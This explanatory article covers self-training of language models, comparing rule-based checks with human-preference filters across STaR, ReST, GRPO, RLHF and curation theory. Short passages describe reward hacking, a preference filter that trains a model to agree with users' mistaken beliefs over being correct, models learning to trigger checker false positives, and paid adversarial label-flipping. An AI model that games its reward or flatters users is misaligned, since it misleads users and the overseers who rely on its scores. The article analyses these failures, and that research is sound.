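# Hand-coded checks and human preference as filters when a model trains on its own outputs

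## Training a model on its own selected outputs

Self-training is a way to improve a language model with text it wrote itself. Developers give the model a set of prompts, collect several outputs for each prompt, score them, and train the model on the outputs that score well. Then they repeat the process with the improved model. The scoring function, called the filter, controls which outputs the model trains on, or how heavily each one counts, so the choice of filter largely determines what the model gets better at.

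According to *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023), the method requires only that a developer can sample from the model and score the samples. Human-written solutions to hard problems are scarce and expensive, while a model can produce as many attempts as computing resources allow. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) describes the approach as common in post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on general text.

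One round of the loop runs as follows:

1. For each prompt $x$, the model generates $K$ outputs $y_1, \dots, y_K$. Sampling involves chance, so the outputs differ.
2. The filter gives each output a score $r(x, y_i)$.
3. A program turns the scores into weights $w_i$. In the simplest case an output gets 1 and stays, or gets 0 and goes.
4. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the heavily weighted outputs more probable, by maximising $\sum_i w_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ over all prompts.
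5. The new model generates the outputs for the next round.

Step 4 trains the model in the same way regardless of why an output scored well. It raises the probability of the whole text, including its length, layout and any mistake the filter missed. Repeated rounds can also narrow the range of what the model writes.

Surveys describe the loop differently. *A Survey on Self-Evolution of Large Language Models* (Tao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) divides it into acquiring experience, refining that experience, updating the model and evaluating the result. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that the loop must run without continuing human annotation, though it may contain automatic verifiers and reward models. A loop in which people rank new outputs every round doesn't meet that condition, but it is still self-training in the broad sense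 because the model learns from its own text.

### Explicit and implicit filters

An explicit filter is a program that applies a rule someone wrote in advance, such as requiring the final answer to match the one on file or the code to pass a set of unit tests. An implicit filter uses an unwritten criterion, which shows only in raters' choices between outputs or in a model fitted to those choices.

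Wang, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement*, make nearly the same distinction between rubrics written by people and a goal that a model learns from preference data. They favour preference data because people struggle to write down everything that a word like "helpful" covers. When they simply asked a model to make its responses more helpful, it tended to add detail, which readers do not always want. Fiction has the same difficulty, because no one has a program that recognises a good short story. In *Bootstrapping Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, harsimony (2022) imagines a model that writes short stories and retrains on the good ones, perhaps chosen by people.

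Suppose a model is asked how many pencils remain after a teacher buys 7 boxes of 12 and hands out 59. The model writes eight solutions, and a program compares the final line of each with the correct answer, "25". Six match. One ends in "35" because the model left out the borrowed ten when subtracting 59 from 84. The last ends in "twenty-five", which is correct but doesn't match "25".

The program accepts six solutions and rejects two, and two of these decisions are wrong. It rejects the correct answer "twenty-five", which is a false negative. It also accepts a false positive, a solution that states 7 × 12 = 74, then makes the same borrowing error in 74 − 59 and gets 25. The two errors cancel, so the final line matches and the model trains on both. Anyone who reads the rule can predict both kinds of mistake before training starts.

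Suppose a model writes four summaries of a long forum post about a flatmate who has stopped paying rent. Summary A covers the dispute and the question that the poster asked. B leaves out the question. C is longer and covers everything, but adds a small detail that is not in the post. D is garbled. A rater ranks them C, A, B, D. She may have put C first because it covers more, because she likes longer text, or because she missed the invented detail. The ranking is consistent with all of these explanations, and a model trained on many such rankings will learn whatever mixture of them influenced the raters.

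Raters usually have instructions. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained raters to judge how faithfully a summary would convey a Reddit post to somebody who could read only the summary. Even the researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. The instructions narrowed the criterion but left much of it to judgement, so the filter was still implicit.

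### Fitting a reward model to choices

Raters are too slow to score every output in a training run. Developers therefore collect a sample of preference judgements, meaning choices of the better of two or more outputs, and train a reward model to predict them. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each output one number $r$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers $y_i$ to $y_j$ at

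$$P(y_i \succ y_j \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{e^{r(x,y_i)} + e^{r(x,y_j)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The ranking of the four summaries contains six pairs: C over A, C over B, and so on. Say the reward model currently scores C at 1.2, A at 0.7, B at 0.1 and D at −2.0. It then predicts that a rater would choose C over A with probability $\sigma(0.5)$, about 62%, and C over D with probability $\sigma(3.2)$, about 96%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that raters actually made more probable. With $y_w$ for the summary that the rater chose and $y_l$ for the other, the loss that Stiennon and colleagues minimised is

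$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big].$$

Stiennon and colleagues built the reward model from a language model that could already summarise, adding a layer that outputs a single number. The training formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. After training, they shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

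It is also a strong assumption that one number can capture how much people prefer an output. If half the raters like long summaries and half like short ones, the fitted scores fall near the middle and reflect neither group's preferences.

### Turning scores into weights

Developers use a score in three main ways. Of the four summaries, a threshold of 0.5 keeps A and C and discards B and D. Ranking the summaries and taking the best one keeps only C. Continuous weighting keeps all four and weights each by some function of its score. With the exponential function, C gets about 50% of the total weight, A 31%, B 17% and D 2%.

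Singh and colleagues fit these variants into one scheme, which they derive from expectation-maximisation, an old statistical method that alternates between estimating something hidden and refitting a model to the estimate. Each round aims at a new distribution over outputs,

$$q(y \mid x) \propto f\big(r(x,y)\big)\, p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

which is the model's present distribution reweighted by some function $f$ that never falls as the reward rises and never goes below zero. Fine-tuning then moves the model towards $q$. Reinforced Self-Training, or ReST, sets $f$ to 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. Reward-weighted regression, a method from robotics, sets $f = e^{r}$. Reward-ranked fine-tuning, or RAFT, takes the highest-scoring sample for each prompt.

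The choice of selection rule matters most for very easy and very hard prompts. A threshold can retain dozens of outputs for an easy prompt and none for a hard one, so the training set drifts towards what the model can already do. Best-of-$K$ contributes one output per prompt even when all $K$ are bad. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, exponential weighting gives a wrong answer more than a third of the weight of a right one, since $e^0 = 1$ and $e^1 \approx 2.7$.

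### STaR, ReST and ReST-EM

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) designed *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner) to get a model to write out its reasoning before it answered, without paying people to write thousands of worked examples. STaR starts with a large set of questions with known answers and a prompt containing about ten worked examples. The model attempts every question once, writing a rationale and then an answer. A program keeps the rationales whose answer matches the known one.

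A question that the model gets wrong adds nothing to the training set at this point, so progress stops when the model solves no new questions. Zelikman and colleagues added a step they call rationalization, in which the model retries each failed question with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. If it now reaches that answer, the new rationale joins the training set without the hint, as if the model had found the solution unaided. Fine-tuning then starts from the original pretrained model, to limit overfitting, and the resulting model begins the next round. The rounds continue until performance levels off.

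When Singh and colleagues tried rationalization in preliminary experiments, they found many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning. This is plausible because a model that already has the answer only needs to write some text that ends with it.

ReST came a year later with an implicit filter. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, applied it to machine translation, where a sentence has many acceptable renderings and exact matching is useless. Their scoring function was a learned reward model that rates a translation against its source sentence. ReST has two nested loops:

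- In the outer loop, Grow, the current model translates each source sentence many times. The new translations join the original human ones, and the reward model scores the whole set.
- In the inner loop, Improve, the model trains on the translations whose reward exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The threshold then rises and the model trains again, on a smaller and better subset.

The thresholds came from the sequence 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. Generating translations takes far more compute than filtering them, so each Grow step is followed by several Improve steps. Each Improve step continues training the model from the previous one at a lower learning rate, because large models quickly overfit small datasets. The human translations stay in the pool to stop the model from drifting, but they must also meet the threshold.

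The threshold is a number that anybody can read. The reward that it cuts is not, and that makes the filter implicit.

Singh and colleagues simplified ReST and returned to a rule-based check. They named their version ReST-EM, after expectation-maximisation, and applied it to competition mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check an answer or run tests. Correct outputs get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, so raising the threshold between those values would not change which outputs are selected. ReST-EM samples many solutions per problem, whereas STaR samples one, and it does not use STaR's rationalization step. Unlike ReST, it adds no human-written solutions and restarts from the base model each round. Singh and colleagues found that restarting gave about the same performance on the training task as continuing from the previous round's model, but much better performance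 on other tasks.

A binary reward on the final result leaves lucky guesses in the training data. *Don't lie to your friends* modifies ReST to address this, in a setting where several models can search for information or answer directly. The modified method first looks for sequences of actions that reliably earn a good reward over many attempts, then picks the best attempt that follows such a sequence.

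### Reinforcement learning and negative weights

In all of these methods the worst that can happen to an output is a weight of zero. Zelikman and colleagues make the connection to reinforcement learning through exactly this property. Write the expected number of correct answers as an objective, take its gradient, and each sample contributes

$$\mathbb{1}(\hat{y} = y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat{y}, \hat{r} \mid x),$$

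where $\hat{r}$ is the rationale, $\hat{y}$ the model's answer and $y$ the known one. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so wrong samples vanish from the sum. STaR is an approximation to this gradient.

Reinforcement learning as developers now practise it usually subtracts a baseline from the reward, and the weights of below-average outputs then turn negative. Training makes those outputs less probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a simple form of this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model samples a group of $G$ outputs for one question, and each output gets the weight

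$$w_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the output's own reward, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

In the pencil example, six of the eight solutions have a reward of 1 and two have a reward of 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted solution has a weight of +0.58 and each rejected one a weight of −1.73. A false negative therefore does more damage than it would under STaR. STaR would only drop the solution that ended in "twenty-five", whereas GRPO pushes its probability down three times as hard as it pushes any accepted solution up. If the program had accepted only two of the eight, the weights would be +1.73 for accepted solutions and −0.58 for rejected ones, so each rare success would count heavily, even if it was a false positive.

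A group of answers that are all right or all wrong gives no information about which outputs are better. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) trains with a variant of GRPO that discards such groups and uses correctness as its only reward.

DeepSeekMath puts supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and reinforcement learning into a single gradient formula, in which a coefficient multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ for each token. The coefficient is 1 for every human-written example in supervised fine-tuning and may be positive or negative in GRPO. ReST-EM draws a whole dataset from the previous round's model before training begins, whereas reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the model as it changes. *ReST-RL* (2025) combines the two approaches by using rewards to select promising partial solutions, having the model write new continuations from them, and applying reinforcement learning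 to those continuations.

Either kind of filter can supply the reward. DeepSeekMath uses GRPO with a learned reward model, Reasoning Curriculum uses an answer check, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the same implementation works for both.

### The RLHF objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way of training against an implicit filter. The developer fits a reward model $r$ to preference judgements and then searches for a model $\pi$ that maximises

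$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the new model's distribution has moved from that of $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. For a single output the penalty is $\beta \log [\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)]$. If an output has become ten times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty therefore reduces its reward by about $2.3\beta$.

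Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from collapsing onto a single style of output, and it keeps the outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, since the reward model's scores mean little on other text. Keeping the outputs close guards against reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without raising the quality the score is meant to measure. Some developers who use an answer check drop the penalty to encourage exploration, as in *Reasoning Curriculum*.

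The optimal policy for this objective is $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. This is exponential weighting again, and a smaller $\beta$ concentrates the model more sharply on high-scoring outputs.

An implicit filter can also change between rounds, while an answer check stays the same. Stiennon and colleagues collected new comparisons on the outputs of newer models and retrained the reward model on the accumulated data. DeepSeekMath describes a similar scheme that mixes in 10% of older data at each update.

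### Cases in between

Many filters in use fit neither definition cleanly. Two questions sort them: whether anyone wrote the criterion down, and who applies it.

| Filter | Written criterion? | Who applies it? | Nearest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a reference answer | Yes: the answer and the matching rule | A program | Explicit |
| Written rubric with a model judge | Yes, in ordinary language | A language model | Mixed |
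| Majority vote among the model's samples | The counting rule, but not the answer | A program, on the model's own votes | Mixed |
| The model grading itself without criteria | No | The model | Implicit |

The 2025 survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* describes SWE-RL, a software-repair system whose reward is an explicit rule that scores how closely the model's code change matches the one human programmers made. A working repair can therefore lose marks if it is written differently.

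A rubric's wording is public, but the model judge, a language model that grades outputs, applies it to each output internally. The wording has a large effect. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a judge asked only "Which summary is better?" disagreed with people much more often than one whose question mentioned important points and unnecessary detail.

Majority voting replaces the answer key with the model's most frequent answer. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* trained a 540-billion-parameter model this way on unlabeled questions. If five of the eight pencil solutions had ended in 35, the vote would have selected 35 and training would have made that mistake more common.

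Self-grading has a related weakness. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026) reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the output.

### Other meanings of the two words

Papers on this subject use "explicit" and "implicit" in conflicting ways. Gulcehre and colleagues call the ReST criterion explicit because the threshold is a stated function, although a learned model supplies the reward. Tayal and colleagues write that a test suite implicitly encodes a reward, which is nearly the reverse of the definition above. In the older search-engine literature that Stiennon and colleagues cite, explicit feedback means ratings and implicit feedback means clicks.

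The word "implicit" is most likely to mislead in the "implicit reward" of direct preference optimization (DPO). This method trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse outputs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It rearranges the closed-form solution of the RLHF objective to give $r(x,y) = \beta \log [\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)]$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward is implicit because the trained model's probabilities contain it, regardless of where the pairs came from. *DeepSeekMath* lists DPO with a rule as its reward function, so the same run can have an implicit reward and an explicit filter.

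Many authors write "rule-based" and "model-based" instead of "explicit" and "implicit", or call a reward "verifiable" when a program can check the output. Rule-based rewards are nearly the same as explicit filters. "Model-based" is broader than "implicit filter" because it covers reward models fitted to people's choices and also model judges that use a written rubric.

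## Theory: what repeated selection does to a model

A short calculation shows how much training on selected outputs strengthens each trait that tends to come with a high score.

### The covariance identity

Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model writes output $y$, and let $w(y)$ be the weight that the filter gives it. If fine-tuning works perfectly, the new model writes $y$ with probability

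$$p'(y) = \frac{w(y)\,p(y)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[w]$ is the average weight under the old model. Now take any trait $q(y)$ that somebody could measure in an output, such as its word count, or whether it is correct (1 or 0). Its average under the new model is $\mathbb{E}[wq]/\mathbb{E}[w]$. Subtracting the old average gives

$$\mathbb{E}'[q] - \mathbb{E}[q] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[wq] - \mathbb{E}[w]\,\mathbb{E}[q]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,q)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}.$$

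The covariance is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to get more weight, whether the filter rewards the trait directly or rewards something that happens to accompany it.

Biologists know this result as part of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. His full equation has a second term for offspring that differ from their parents. Here, that term corresponds to imperfect fine-tuning, since a model trained on a set of outputs doesn't reproduce that set exactly. Most of the theory below leaves this term out, and the omission matters when comparing the theory with experiments.

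### Four kinds of answer

Suppose a model's answers are either correct or wrong and either short or long, and all four combinations are equally common. An exact check gives weight 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones. After one round, every answer is correct and half are still long, because length did not covary with the weight.

A rater might replace the check and give each answer one point for being correct and one for being long. If each answer is weighted by $e^{\text{score}}$, a long, correct answer gets a weight of $e^2 \approx 7.4$. A short correct answer and a long wrong one each get $e \approx 2.7$, and a short wrong one gets 1.

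| Answer type | Start | Exact check, round 1 | Rater, round 1 | Rater, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and long | 25% | 50% | 53% | 91% |
| Correct and short | 25% | 50% | 20% | 4.5% |
| Wrong and long | 25% | 0% | 20% | 4.5% |
| Wrong and short | 25% | 0% | 7% | 0.2% |

After one round, 73% of the answers are correct and 73% are long. After three rounds, both figures are 95%. The rater's filter increases the share of long answers exactly as much as the share of correct ones, but somebody who tracked only correctness would call the training a success.

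Once every answer passes the exact check, further rounds with that filter change nothing, because all the weights equal 1 and the covariance is zero for every trait. The rater's filter keeps changing the model until every answer has the same score, so it continues to remove short correct answers.

An exact check for correctness can still change the length of a model's answers if length and correctness are correlated in its samples. Suppose 40% of the answers are correct and long, 10% correct and short, 10% wrong and long, and 40% wrong and short. Keeping only the correct ones raises the share of long answers from 50% to 80% in one round, although the check doesn't measure length.

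A filter can even reduce a trait that the rater values. When a user states a mistaken belief, an answer can either agree with the user or be correct. Suppose the rater gives 1 point for correctness and 2 for agreement. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, agreement rises to 73% after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three, while correctness falls from 50% to 5%.

With exponential weighting, each round multiplies the odds of one type of answer over another by $e^{d}$, where $d$ is the difference between their scores. Small score differences therefore add up, and a lead of 0.1 points changes the odds as much over thirty rounds as a lead of 1 point does over three.

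### Users who pick one of several samples

Many people filter a model's outputs without being asked to rate anything. Midjourney, an image generator, produces four pictures for each prompt, and the user can enlarge a favourite. JourneyDB, a public dataset, contains only pictures that users enlarged. A developer who trains on JourneyDB is therefore training on data that users' preferences have implicitly filtered.

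Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what such picking does over many rounds. In each round the current model $p_t$ produces $K$ samples, and a user picks sample $k$ with probability

$$P(\hat{y} = y_k) = \frac{e^{r(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(y_j)}},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula extended from two options to $K$. The next model trains on the picks alone. It never receives the scores $r$ or the samples that the users passed over.

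The size of the pool limits how fast the model can change, because one round of picking from $K$ outputs can make an output at most $K$ times as probable. In the agreement example, one round raises agreement from 50% to 62% when picking from pairs, to 68% when picking from four, and to 73% when picking from a very large pool, which matches exponential weighting.

For large $K$, the model after $t$ rounds is $p_t(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$. This is the RLHF solution with penalty strength $\beta = 1/t$, so running more rounds is equivalent to weakening the penalty. For example, three rounds of selection have the same effect as RLHF with $\beta = 1/3$, although nobody has fitted a reward model or chosen a penalty.

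The covariance identity also gives the speed of improvement. Put $e^{r}$ in place of both the weight and the trait, and the covariance becomes a variance. Ferbach and colleagues proved a version for any pool size:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward that the starting model can reach. The result is about $e^{r}$ and not $r$ itself. Reward rises quickly while the outputs differ in reward and slowly once they are alike. In the limit the average reaches its maximum and the variance vanishes.

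Repeated selection eventually leaves only the top-scoring outputs, in their original proportions, provided that the starting model gave them some probability. How much variety survives depends on how many outputs share the top score. An exact check gives every correct answer the same score, so in this idealised setting both short and long correct answers survive. If a rater slightly prefers some correct answers to others, only the favourites survive.

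### Mixing in real data

A developer can slow this narrowing by adding real data in every round. Ferbach and colleagues give real data a share of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and users' picks the rest. They prove that the average of $e^{r}$ stays above its starting value and, if $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$, that the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) \le -\log\big(1 - \lambda(K-1)\big).$$

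With pools of four, the condition requires more than three quarters of the training data to be real. The theorem gives no guarantee to a developer who trains mostly on the model's own outputs.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. They trained an image generator on its 50,000 training pictures, then repeatedly generated 50,000 new ones, used scores from a separate image classifier to select 2,500, and retrained the generator. When the score was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, the generator ended up producing little except airplanes.

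The second test scored each picture by the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class. The class shares drifted further apart over the retraining rounds, even though the score was not defined to favour any class. This happened because a classifier is more confident about some classes than others, so class membership covaried with the score. When two thirds of the training data were real pictures, the class shares stayed roughly equal, while the average score rose and then levelled off. At that mixture, the theorem covers only picks from pairs, so it does not fully account for the stability seen in the test.

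The scores came from a classifier, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't measure human preferences. Human curators may add their own biases. Ferbach and colleagues cite Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a dataset of rated synthetic images whose raters, according to its documentation, came mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

### Curators who work against the users

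So far every curator has had the same preferences. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, suppose instead that a fraction $\phi$ of the picks comes from people with a different reward, $\tilde r$. Their motivating case is a company that pays people to choose bad outputs on a rival's platform. The same algebra applies to careless raters or a minority with unusual tastes.

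For a large pool, the covariance identity splits the change in the genuine users' average of $e^{r}$ into two parts:

$$(1-\phi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}[e^{r}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]} \;+\; \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}[e^{r}, e^{\tilde r}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tilde r}]}.$$

The first part is never negative. If the two rewards tend to rise together, the second part is positive, and the model still converges on what genuine users like. If one reward tends to fall as the other rises, the outcome depends on which part is larger, and Wei and Zhang show that steady improvement is no longer guaranteed. This doesn't necessarily leave genuine users worse off, since a few weak opponents may only slow the improvement.

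In one CIFAR-10 experiment, simulated users preferred the classes in a fixed order, with airplanes worth 10 points and the last class worth 1. A generator that produced all ten classes equally would average 5.5. After one round with unaltered preference labels, the average was 6.36. When an attack reversed 20% of the labels, chosen to do the most damage, the average was between 5.47 and 5.65, depending on the attack method. Over further rounds, the attacked generator produced mostly the least popular classes. Reversing the same number of labels at random did less harm. The generator still produced a fair number of airplanes and cars, though results varied greatly between runs.

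The attack did not noticeably reduce image quality, so a developer who monitored image quality would have missed it. Adding real data was a weak defence because it moved the mix of classes towards that of the real data, which is not the mix users preferred.

### Several preferences at once

Disagreement among raters can also do some good. If 60% of raters give long answers one extra point and 40% give short answers one extra point, raters will choose the long answer in about 55% of pairs with one long and one short answer. A reward model fitted to all their choices together would score long answers about 0.19 higher. With exponential weighting, that small lead turns an even split into 86% long answers after ten rounds and 98% after twenty, and the minority's preference eventually vanishes from the outputs.

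If each pick instead comes from one rater drawn at random, who chooses from a large pool, the share of long answers settles at about 72%. Once long answers are common, a rater who likes them changes their share little by picking another, while a rater who likes short answers greatly increases the share of short ones, which have become rare.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, proved a general version of this. Their pipeline applies one reward function with probability $q$ and a second with probability $1-q$. They assume that each reward has its own separate region of near-best outputs, and that outputs outside both regions lose probability every round. The share $a$ of outputs in the first region, if it settles, then satisfies

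$$\frac{q-\kappa}{1-\kappa} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{q}{1-\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ measures how much each reward also favours the other's region. (The formula here takes that leakage to be equal in both directions.) With no leakage, $a$ equals $q$ exactly, so a preference applied 30% of the time gets 30% of the outputs. Falahati and colleagues also show that this split is the bargain that maximises the weighted product of the two sides' gains, a standard notion of fair compromise in game theory.

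When each rater chooses from a pool of only two answers, the 60:40 example no longer settles at a mixture. In every round, long answers win 55% of the pairs that contain one long and one short answer, however common long answers have become, so their share climbs towards 100%. Drawing raters at random protects a minority's preference only if the pool is large enough for its members to find an answer they like.

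On CIFAR-10, Falahati and colleagues measured diversity by the entropy of the class shares, which can be converted to an effective number of equally common classes. With one preference, the entropy ended at 0.032, equivalent to about one class. With two balanced preferences it ended at 1.098, or about three classes, and with five it ended at 1.687, or between five and six. Image quality also improved.

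Unequal preferences led to much lower entropy. When one of two preferences applied 30% of the time, entropy was 0.036, almost the same as with a single preference. At 40%, it was 0.791. Well-separated rewards should have preserved a 30% share. Either the two rewards overlapped more than in the ideal case, or real retraining lost rare outputs that the perfect update would have kept.

A test on text used GPT-2, a small language model, with two target lengths. The further apart the targets were, the more varied the lengths stayed over the rounds. In a simulation with two preferences close together, the model collapsed to a compromise between them. Disagreement therefore preserves variety better when it is sharp than when it is mild.

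### Models that train on each other's outputs

Text and images on the web come from many models, so a developer who collects them also trains on outputs that passed other developers' filters. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models, each trained on a mixture of real data, its own outputs and the other model's outputs. The pair settles at a stable point if both mixtures contain enough real data. More curation according to the users' reward always improves the result for a single model, but it may not for two interacting models.

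Their example has a caption writer and an image generator that feed each other. Two numbers describe the captions, and users care only about the first. Curation pushes the captions by $(1, -1)$, which raises the first number and lowers the second. Captions shape the images and images shape the next captions, so each push comes back transformed by a matrix $W$. Where the captions settle, they satisfy

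$$\theta = W\theta + \lambda \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $\lambda$ is the amount of curation. With the values that Zhang and colleagues chose, each extra unit of $\lambda$ lowers the number that users care about by one half.

Those particular values have a flaw. The loop multiplies deviations in one direction by about −1.64 per cycle, so repeated retraining would swing ever further from the solution and never reach it. A weaker loop does settle and still gives the reversal. With

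$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -0.4 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

each unit of curation lowers the first number by 0.29. The curators raise it directly, but they also lower the second number, and the loop carries that loss back into the first.

In a larger simulation, curating one model helped both models when the coupling between them was weak. When the coupling was strong, curation still helped the curated model but harmed the other, and a developer who measured only the curated model would have missed the harm.

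### Errors in a pass/fail check

The exact check in the four-answer example made no mistakes. Real checks make two kinds, and together with the model's success rate they determine how clean the training set is. Let $b$ be the share of outputs that are correct before filtering, $n$ the false-negative rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. The check keeps $b(1-n)$ correct outputs and $(1-b)f$ wrong ones, so the correct share of what it keeps is

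$$\frac{b(1-n)}{b(1-n) + (1-b)f}.$$

A model that is right 20% of the time produces 200 correct outputs and 800 wrong ones in every 1,000. A strict check that rejects 14% of the correct outputs and accepts 1% of the wrong ones keeps 172 correct and 8 wrong, so the filtered set is 96% correct. A more lenient check that rejects 8% of the correct outputs and accepts 10% of the wrong ones keeps 184 correct and 80 wrong, so the filtered set is only 70% correct.

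The lenient check accepts slightly more correct answers and ten times as many wrong ones. Because wrong answers outnumber correct ones four to one, the false-positive rate matters much more than the false-negative rate. The two checks differ most on hard problems.

| Correct before filtering | Kept set, strict check | Kept set, lenient check |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% correct | 16% correct |
| 20% | 96% correct | 70% correct |
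| 80% | 99.7% correct | 97% correct |

This formula is the covariance identity in another form. The covariance between passing the check and being correct is $b(1-b)(1-n-f)$. Gupta and Joshi (2026) call the last factor $J$ in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. In GRPO, random checking errors multiply the learning signal by $J$ and by a further factor that comes from dividing by the standard deviation. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers pass at a higher rate than right ones, and training makes the model worse.

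The two checks are nearly equal by this measure, with $J = 0.85$ for the strict one and 0.82 for the lenient one, but their kept sets differ by 26 percentage points. A check that is adequate for reinforcement learning under random errors may be a poor choice for fine-tuning on the outputs that pass it.

### Why error rates change during training

Suppose a developer measures the lenient check before training and finds the 8% and 10% error rates. The effect of these errors over several rounds depends on whether they are random.

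Random errors in the check slow improvement but don't prevent it. If the check errs independently each time, every round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $(1-n)/f$, or 9.2. The correct share rises from 20% to 70% after one round, 95% after two, and above 99% after three.

A program, however, usually gives the same output the same verdict every time, so answers that pass in the first round, right or wrong, pass again in the second. In the idealised update, every output of the new model passes, all the weights are equal and the correct share stays at 70% permanently. The program hasn't changed, but its false-positive rate on the new model's wrong answers is now 100%, because training has removed the wrong answers that it could reject.

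Real training can end worse than this standstill, because a model may learn a general trick from a few false positives and apply it to prompts it used to answer honestly. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs at first than on whether the model can learn to trigger it. Even a rare false positive may halt or undo progress if the model can reproduce it reliably. Random flips mostly slow learning, though they can also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

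A stronger model may also make mistakes that are harder to catch. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without reference answers that caught 68% of wrong outputs from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. That measurement compared different generators rather than following one model through training. For checkers that do have a reference answer, published error rates vary widely and almost all come from fixed sets of outputs, so Gupta and Joshi treat it as a hypothesis that mistakes become harder to catch as a model improves.

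### When checking prevents model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of quality that can follow when models train on the outputs of earlier models. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how good a check must be to prevent it. They analysed a simple case in which a model labels examples with one of two classes, a check discards some of the labels, and a new classifier trains on the rest. If $p$ is the share of wrong labels before checking, the result depends on a threshold

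$$p_* = \frac{1}{1 + f/(1-n)}.$$

With unlimited data, the new classifier is perfect when $p$ is below the threshold $p_*$ and learns the reverse of the true labels when $p$ is above it. By the formula for the kept set, half of the kept labels are correct at the threshold. The threshold is 50% with no check, 90% with the lenient check, and 99% with the strict one.

These thresholds look lenient because a classifier outputs only one label for each input. Given enough data, it learns the correct label when 70% of the training labels are correct, because they outnumber the wrong ones. A language model that learns to imitate the kept set would write wrong answers about 30% of the time. The theorem describes when selected data still contain enough information to recover the truth, which is easier to achieve than making every training example correct.

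Feng and colleagues then tried a task closer to text generation. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to write out the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, using 200,000 solved examples. Its single best attempt was within 1% of the true values for 20.2% of matrices. For 60.4% of matrices, at least one of its 50 most probable attempts was that close. The model's own probabilities did not help to identify the accurate attempts, since choosing the one it rated most probable gave a success rate of 19.2%.

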